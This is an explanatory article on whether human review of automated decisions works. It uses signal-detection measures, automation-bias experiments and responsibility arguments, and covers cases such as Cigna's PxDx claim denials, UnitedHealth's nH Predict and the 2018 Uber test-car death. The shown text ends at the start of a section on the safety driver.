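# Human review of AI decisions: measuring whether it works, who carries the blame, and how reviewers' findings reach the people who maintain the system

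## What human review of AI decisions is for, and how its quality is measured

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines what an AI system has produced and has the power to accept, change or stop it. Radiologists review the findings of diagnostic software, caseworkers review risk scores, and programmers review the commands that an AI coding tool proposes to run. Researchers and lawmakers mostly call this practice "human oversight". Anyone who examines the system's output is a reviewer, whatever their job title.

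Organisations have people review AI decisions for several reasons. AI systems make mistakes, including some that a person would recognise at once. People want somebody to answer for decisions that affect them. In some fields the law requires a reviewer, as with the systems that European law classes as high-risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose. That purpose has the advantage of being checkable. If a reviewer is there to limit the harm from a system's errors, it makes sense to count the errors that remain after review.

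Regulators have started to doubt that human review reliably reduces harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), merely adding a person is unlikely to stop a system from harming people, and organisations that count on that person may test the system less carefully.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

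Human review can mean three different arrangements. Under approval, no output takes effect until a reviewer accepts it; engineers call this having a "human in the loop". Under monitoring, the system acts by itself while a reviewer watches and can step in or stop it (a "human on the loop"). Under audit, a reviewer examines decisions after they have taken effect, usually a sample or those someone has contested. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made similar distinctions in a talk at a 2025 research seminar, summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

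Approval gives the reviewer the most control, because a bad output can't do harm until someone approves it. It is also slow, and the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput", that is, when many cases must be reviewed in a given time. A small exercise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to find the mistakes in an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking everything properly is close to doing the job again, and organisations normally buy such a system to save that work.

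Monitoring scales better, but the reviewer has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, then act in whatever time the situation allows. Audit removes the time pressure, and an auditor who sees many cases together can notice a pattern that no single case would reveal, such as worse results for one group of people. However, the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time of the audit, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction.

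### What successful review would look like

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the same 2025 seminar, gives the most developed account of what human oversight should achieve. It defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness: handover, error detection and synergy.

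One of the paper's examples is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. Handover means that a radiologist takes over when the software breaks down or is given a scan outside its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the software appears to be working, and the radiologist has to notice that it has missed a bleed and overrule it. Synergy requires the radiologist to overrule the software when it is wrong and accept its answer when it is right, reliably enough that the two together do better than either would alone. A hospital could be excellent at handover and poor at error detection, because a wrong answer is usually harder to notice than a crash.

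Gaube and colleagues also argue that a single reviewer is seldom enough, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, the radiologist corrects an individual patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers review the software's performance across many patients and can retrain or redesign it. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring the hospital to have the model retrained.

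Model curators are the people in the systemic layer who choose, tune, update and withdraw a model or a set of rules. They may work for the hospital, the software company or both. Gaube and colleagues have reviewers flag to this layer any risk they can't deal with themselves. The feedback channel is the route by which reviewers' corrections reach the model curators and an answer comes back. Without one, a radiologist can correct the same mistake every morning for a year, protecting each patient, while the software keeps making it.

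The framework's creators turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template seems useful for finding gaps in an oversight plan, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers catch more errors in organisations that use it.

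### Counting what reviewers catch

The easily available measures of whether reviewers catch errors are poor. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses measures from signal detection theory, the part of psychology that deals with yes-or-no judgements from noisy evidence. The signal here is an error by the system. A reviewer judges how likely an output is to be wrong and overrides it if that likelihood seems high enough. The reviewer can override a wrong output (a hit) or accept it (a miss), and can override a correct output (a false alarm) or accept it (a correct rejection).

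The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers catch. The false-override rate is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. A manager can read throughput and the override rate from a log, but calculating the detection and false-override rates requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong.

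Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 400 are wrong. Two teams each review all 10,000 in the same time, and each overrides 300. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, overriding a wrong one corrects it, and overriding a correct one creates a new error.

| | No review | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
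| System errors caught | 0 | 60 | 240 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 240 | 60 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| False-override rate | 0% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Errors remaining | 400 | 580 | 220 |

Team A leaves 580 errors, more than there would have been without any review, while Team B leaves 220. A report that lists only cases reviewed and overrides made would show the same figures for both teams.

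The general rule is short. Let N be the number of decisions, E the number of wrong ones, d the detection rate and f the false-override rate. After review the number of errors is

E − dE + f(N − E).

Review therefore helps only if dE > f(N − E), or equivalently, if d/f > (N − E)/E. With 9,600 correct decisions and 400 wrong ones, the threshold is 24. Team A's ratio is 6 and Team B's is 96.

This treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Missing a cancer, for example, is worse than ordering an unnecessary second test. Team A catches one error for every four it introduces, so it would be worth having if each error it caught mattered more than four times as much as each one it introduced. That could well be true in some clinics, but someone has to show it with numbers that can't be worked out from the override rate.

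Langer and colleagues further separate two things that both affect the detection rate. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given a certain amount of evidence. In the standard version of the theory, one measures sensitivity by a quantity written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate),

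where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Team A's d′ is about 0.92 and Team B's about 2.75.

If a manager responds to Team A's 15% detection rate by telling the team to challenge the system more often, the team's response bias will change but its sensitivity won't. On the standard model, by the time Team A caught as many errors as Team B, it would also be overturning roughly 2,400 correct decisions. Raising sensitivity requires other changes, such as better information on the screen, more time or more expertise.

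In practice, the manager doesn't know the figure of 400 and has to estimate it, and each way of doing so has a drawback. An organisation can slip test cases with known answers into the normal work, as airports do with images of weapons. It can also have a second, independent reviewer check a sample of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system, because every missed error is one of these. A third option is to use the appeal overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. This is often the only figure outsiders can get, but it covers only people who knew they could appeal and had the energy to do it.

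The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a system that helps Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This looks like rubber-stamping and may be, but a 5% override rate is as compatible with officers like Team B, whose interventions are few and mostly right, as it is with officers like Team A. To tell which they resemble, one would have to know what happened in the cases.

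Those who inspect such arrangements face a related choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources (Langer, Lazar and Baum, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course, but neither fact helps much in judging whether a team resembles A or B.

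### Why capable people miss errors

The usual explanation for a low detection rate is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence, or to stop looking because the machine raised no alarm. It needn't involve laziness. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system nearly always works, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

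Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They told 48 participants that an AI system was 96% accurate, then asked them to use it to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and zero in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

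Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and their unaided accuracy stayed steady, so the heart sounds hadn't become harder. In effect, the AI's answers led participants away from correct answers they could have reached themselves. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly whether anything had changed.

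The experiment also tested a popular remedy, which is to have reviewers make an independent judgement before the recommendation appears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among the "known" interventions, and the EDPS suggests something similar. Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from it. In the final block, participants who had committed themselves first did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer from the start (65%). This evidence is limited because each group had 24 people, over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and real systems rarely decline to zero in 40 cases. Even so, the remedy needs testing wherever someone proposes to rely on it.

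*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) has data on how much of the problem comes from the machine and how much from seeing any earlier answer. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the mark was always wrong by three points. A list showed which answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark.

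When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed an algorithm had given it, ending up 1.59 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.39 points for those who believed a colleague had. (The researchers' regression puts the difference higher, at 0.30 points, or 22%.) When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Most of the shortfall in correction also occurred with the human label, which suggests that people hold on to an existing answer whoever it came from. A reviewer who starts from a finished decision is therefore at a disadvantage even without any particular faith in computers.

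Some people make the opposite error. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, discusses automation bias alongside "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgement even after evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. In the terms used above, automation bias lowers the detection rate and algorithm aversion raises the false-override rate. Training that reduces one bias may well increase the other.

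The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the older argument behind these experiments in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms that the EDPS quotes at length. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

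Reviewers also lose practice. People who do the work themselves stay good at it by handling ordinary cases all day. Once a reliable system takes over those cases, people are left with the rare failures, which are likely to be harder than anything in their old routine. Gaube and colleagues, citing Bainbridge, call it a central dilemma that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They think organisations will have to pay for training whose only purpose is to maintain that expertise.

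A review team that reduces errors can start adding them when the system improves, even if the team does its work as well as before. Suppose the model curators improve the system until it makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, down from 400, and Team B keeps the same detection and false-override rates. Team B now catches 30 errors but overturns about 62 correct decisions, which leaves 82 errors where the system alone would have left 50. A sensible team would override less often as the system improved, but the heart-sound experiment still produced the same pattern. When the AI was 90% accurate, people using it were 81% accurate, and they improved on its answers only after it had deteriorated.

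### What a reviewer needs, and who is responsible without it

If measurement reveals a team like Team A, the next step is to find out why it performs as it does. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to be effective.

Causal power means that the reviewer can actually change the outcome. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone in the office ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

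Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough to see that there is a risk and what would avert it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary, but a reviewer who has only a few seconds per case, or sees only a score without reasons, may well know too little. The participants listening to heart sounds had causal power, since their answer was final, but most of them didn't realise that the system had failed.

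Self-control means the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Reviewers can lose it when they are exhausted or when the job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, but incentives can work against this. Reviewers who must file a report after every override may let through errors they have noticed because agreeing is less trouble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes requiring a written reason for agreement as well.

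Sterz and colleagues say they were deliberately vague about how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. The conditions are best used to diagnose a poor detection rate, and can't replace measuring it.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, though they caution against reading this as a legal test. On this view, a reviewer who lacked any one of them was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if they signed the decision. Liability laundering is the use of such a nominal sign-off to move responsibility away from the people who built, bought or configured the system. Gaube and colleagues describe individual overseers becoming scapegoats for designers and organisations as a result. This worry became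 prominent after an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Real cases are seldom so clear-cut. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, many of them wrong. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS thinks the staff had the power and understanding to intervene, but that the targets distorted their intentions. If so, Sterz and colleagues' reasoning would make them morally responsible, jointly with the managers who set the targets. But Sterz and colleagues also hold that severe time pressure can destroy epistemic access, and an official with no time to open the file doesn't know that the debt is false. Whether the staff had distorted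 intentions or lacked epistemic access depends on how much time they had for each case and what happened to those who took longer.

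## Health insurance denials: fast sign-off by company doctors

Records from the American health insurer Cigna show how much time reviewers spent on each case. Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to decide whether to pay certain medical bills. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described the process in March 2023, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

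American insurers generally pay only for care they consider "medically necessary". In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna calls these doctors medical directors, and they are the reviewers in this case.

### How PxDx works

PxDx is a rule that matches procedures to diagnoses. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justify each one. When a physician sends Cigna a bill with a code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, software checks whether the diagnosis is listed for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays the claim automatically, without human review.

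If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial. According to former employees, medical directors sign these denials electronically in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 claims took about 10 seconds. The patient then gets a letter refusing payment, signed by the medical director. The physician can resubmit the bill with another diagnosis code, and the physician or the patient can appeal.

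PxDx gives the same answer for the same pair of codes until somebody edits the list. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated in a court filing that it isn't an "algorithm", but admitted that the company has used it to determine whether services are medically necessary. Most programmers would call such a lookup an algorithm, though Cigna is right that it involves no machine learning.

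Human review is still useful when the system is a fixed rule, because fixed rules also make mistakes. The rule's list of accepted reasons for a test may omit a good one, or the billing code may leave out something in the patient's file. A doctor who opened the file could catch either problem.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

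Cost helps explain why the first review was so thin. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that low-cost claims had been cheaper to pay than to review. Former executives said the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It had expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At those prices, a conventional review would have cost more than it saved.

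### What a medical director can do in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor.

Spending five minutes on each of the same denials would have taken medical directors 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would have required many more medical directors and called it an "administrative hassle".

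A few medical directors issued most of the denials. One denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, but ProPublica's account mentions no measure of whether the denials were right.

Cigna disputes this account. When ProPublica asked whether the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, it called that description "incorrect". It told Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, that a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, receiving no more than 50 at a time. In a longer reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and denies less than 1% of its total claims this way. It also says that nobody goes without care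 because of the review, which takes place after treatment. Most patients owe nothing extra, according to Cigna, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for a refused claim.

These points concern how much harm a wrong denial does, and some of them seem fair. A refused bill for a skin peel matters less than a refused operation. But no person reviews the claims in the 94%, so that figure can't show how carefully doctors review the other 6%. Cigna's public replies also don't offer a different figure from 1.2 seconds. The batch limit is compatible with 1.2 seconds per claim, since a batch of 50 would take a minute.

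The detection rate here would be the share of wrongly flagged claims that medical directors remove from the batch and pay. Nobody has published it, and the spreadsheet figures appear to count only denials, so even the override rate is unknown. A doctor who sees no patient records can catch only errors visible in the codes, and is unlikely to catch many of those in about a second. If the former employees are right, the medical directors had causal power but hardly any epistemic access, and their sign-off is a plausible case of liability laundering.

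This kind of review also gives the people who maintain the list almost no feedback. A medical director who never opens a file has no corrections to report. If a physician resubmits a bill with a better code, that bill gets paid, but the list doesn't change. Appeals could reveal gaps in the list, but Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

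Several Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that software had made the decision instead. Cigna answered that medical directors made the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that answer in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that Cigna could not reasonably read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The plaintiffs also relied on a California law under which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote of this claim that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the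 algorithm.

This is probably the clearest statement by an American court that a reviewer's sign-off can be too quick to count. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. The judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that Cigna breached its duties as plan administrator and violated California's law on unfair business practices, but dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits themselves.

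The judge did settle one factual point in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx denials always come with a particular letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had never been sent one. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled those three people's claims. Their mistake suggests how hard it is for patients to work out who or what refused a bill.

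In August 2026, the case had two named plaintiffs left and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed that month. Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million Cigna members. Under the timetable proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose this request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is in progress in Connecticut.

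How the medical directors reviewed claims may affect whether the case can proceed as a class action, as well as its final outcome. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe their suit as a challenge to denials "en masse without meaningful medical review". A class action requires questions that its members have in common. If doctors signed batches of denials unread, millions of people have much the same complaint, but if they considered each claim separately, as Cigna maintains, the complaints may be too different to try together.

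### nH Predict and the people who work with it

The dispute over nH Predict involves a real predictive model and higher stakes. It arose in Medicare Advantage, the part of the American public health programme for older people in which private insurers provide cover. After a hospital stay, some patients need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation before they can go home. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages this care for several insurers. Its nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a facility by comparing them with earlier patients.

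Whether an estimate like this is useful, harmless or harmful depends largely on what happens to employees who disagree with it. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to individual patients, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to averages, staff could have extended one patient's stay by shortening another's. In either case, employees who often found the estimate too short would have missed their target, even if they were right.

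According to The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*, UnitedHealth says that it doesn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay. This could be formally true even if STAT's report is accurate, because an employee can have full authority to depart from an estimate and a strong reason never to do so, like the Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides.

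Families of former patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care without human review and that the software has a 90% error rate. News reports have often repeated that figure, but the plaintiffs infer it from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and no test of the software has found such a rate.

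The lawsuit may produce better evidence. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the development and use of nH Predict and on the company's oversight of AI. The plaintiffs are entitled to learn how the software works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making". The court also allowed them to obtain documents on government investigations and on how employees were trained to use AI.

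However, it refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on naviHealth employees' incentives for using nH Predict. If STAT's account is right, incentives are the most likely reason a reviewer would follow the estimate despite having the authority to depart from it. The plaintiffs may have to work out what the incentives were from training materials and oversight records.

### What a 95% overturn rate proves

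In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published the best figures so far on denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for approval in advance, where a denial could delay or prevent care. It covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They had 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

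The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they processed themselves and other contractors denied 9% of theirs. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

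The table shows what the overall rates mean for 10,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved at first | 8,800 |
| Denied | 1,200 |
| Denied and never appealed | 984 |
| Denied, appealed and upheld | 11 |
| Denied, appealed and reversed | 205 |

The 205 reversals are 95% of the appeals but only about 17% of the denials. Nobody re-examined the other 984 denials, or 82%. Let u be the share of those that were wrong, and for the moment count every reversal as an error. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

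0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82u = 0.171 + 0.82u.

The appeal data are compatible with anything from 17% to 99% of denials being wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The figure is 17% if none of them were and 58% if half were. It reaches 95% only if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

The appealed denials may not be typical of the rest, because patients and their doctors choose which ones to appeal. A hospital doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong or the insurer has obviously missed something, so the unappealed denials would more often be correct. But many of these patients are old and very ill, have to decide within days where to go next, and in some cases have nobody to argue for them. They may accept a bad decision or pay for care themselves, so many of the 984 unappealed denials could still be wrong. The true share of wrong denials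 is probably well below 95% and well above 17%, but the study can't narrow the range further.

A denial may also be reversed because the provider sent information with the appeal that was missing from the original request, rather than because the first decision was a mistake. A reviewer can't be blamed for overlooking a document that nobody sent, and such cases would bring the lower figure of 17% down. But a reviewer who sees that a document is missing could ask for it before refusing the request.

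Missing documents may not fully explain the reversals, though. In a companion study, insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to AHA, the hospitals' trade association. Providers presumably leave documents out of those requests too. For nursing facilities, UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer with a reversal rate that high is either receiving very incomplete requests or denying many that it can't defend. Either way, it has good reason to change how it handles the first request.

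AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general's reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to Connole. These variations may justify checking requests closely, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly every appealed nursing-facility denial.

The study is weaker evidence about nH Predict than some coverage implies. The Spokesman-Review links the higher denial rates to companies "using the algorithm", but the inspector general's summary names only naviHealth and doesn't mention its software. The study also concerns whether patients were admitted, while nH Predict estimates how long they will stay. naviHealth may deny more requests because of its software, its targets, its staff or the kind of cases it receives. A further weakness of the plaintiffs' 90% figure is that it is the share of appealed denials that were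 overturned. It is little guide to the denials that nobody appealed, and it doesn't directly measure how accurately nH Predict forecasts a stay.

Independent clinicians could estimate how many unappealed denials were wrong by re-reading a random sample of them without knowing what the insurer had decided. A sample of 400 would give an estimate to within about five percentage points and, at half an hour per file, would take 200 hours. The inspector general did something similar for a 2022 report. Its reviewers examined a sample of Medicare Advantage denials of all kinds and found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure isn't comparable with the 2026 results, since it covers other services and an earlier year, but unlike appeal results, it isn't limited to denials that were appealed.

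Even without such a sample, the inspector general's figures show where to look for problems. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Denial rates also ranged from 0.4% to 23% across insurers. A reviewer handling one request at a time would be unlikely to notice either pattern. The inspector general recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests, investigate these differences and address any problems in the first reviews. CMS did not say whether it agreed with the recommendations on nursing facilities.

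### Whether the new laws require review or only a name

Several states have responded to these disputes by requiring a person to take part in denials. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes recent laws that differ in how much that person must do.

The weakest kind of law forbids insurers to deny care solely on the basis of AI. Maryland and Nebraska have laws like this. Under a literal reading, an insurer might comply by having a doctor approve each denial, however quickly. Cigna, which maintains that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, could also argue that such laws don't apply to the system.

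California's SB 1120 goes further, requiring a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary by considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A clinician who never looked at the patient's history would be breaking this law. It covers other software tools as well as AI, so arguing over whether PxDx counts as AI would help an insurer less there. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software and requires insurers to review its performance periodically, but it doesn't require them to measure how often their clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

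Arizona's HB 2175 has the strongest wording about the reviewer. Clinical staff must "individually review" denials of advance approval, and medical directors must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An insurer covered by this law would probably violate it if its doctors signed batches of denials without reading them, as former employees say Cigna's doctors did. But the violation might be hard to prove, because the quoted duties concern how a doctor thinks, and a signature doesn't show whether the doctor thought carefully before agreeing with the software.

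A law that Indiana passed in March 2026 is narrower but may be easier to enforce. It forbids insurers from using automated systems to reduce what they pay on a claim for reasons of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. An insurer's computers can log whether someone opened the record, so an inspector could check that this happened, though opening a record doesn't guarantee good judgement.

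Medicare has a similar problem in its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste. CMS says that "appropriately licensed clinicians" make every recommendation not to pay, following standard, evidence-based procedures. That promise doesn't include a minimum time per case or a published detection rate.

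The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that the companies can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care. A company clinician who overrides a wrong denial therefore costs the employer money. This is a reason to check the clinicians' work independently, though it doesn't show that they are careless. The EFF also alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% usual in Medicare Advantage. The low rate alone doesn't establish that the decisions are bad, because it could also reflect a deliberate focus on treatments that are often wasteful.

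In January 2026 the EFF asked CMS for records on the WISeR pilot's safeguards and performance. The EFF says it got no answer, and in March it sued for the records, which might show whether the pilot's clinicians are reviewing anything. The suit doesn't seek to stop the pilot.

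## The 2018 Uber test-car death: who answers when the human monitor fails

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The car kept going unless she stopped it, so she was monitoring its decisions rather than approving them, unlike the doctors who had to sign Cigna's denials.

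The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, is the fullest account.

### What the software detected, and why it didn't brake

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar picked up Herzberg about 350 feet ahead.

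| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
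| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had followed her for more than five seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking steadily into the car's path. The software also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

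Uber knew that people jaywalk. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In practice, Uber relied on the operator to cover a known gap in the software.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency when avoiding a crash would take very hard or very abrupt braking. It then waited one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and braking violently for no reason is also dangerous. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that would prevent the crash. If it wouldn't, the car was designed to slow down gently and sound an alarm, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

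The Volvo's own automatic braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Without any response from her, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of the variations and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three.

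Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

### What Vasquez was doing, and what Uber checked

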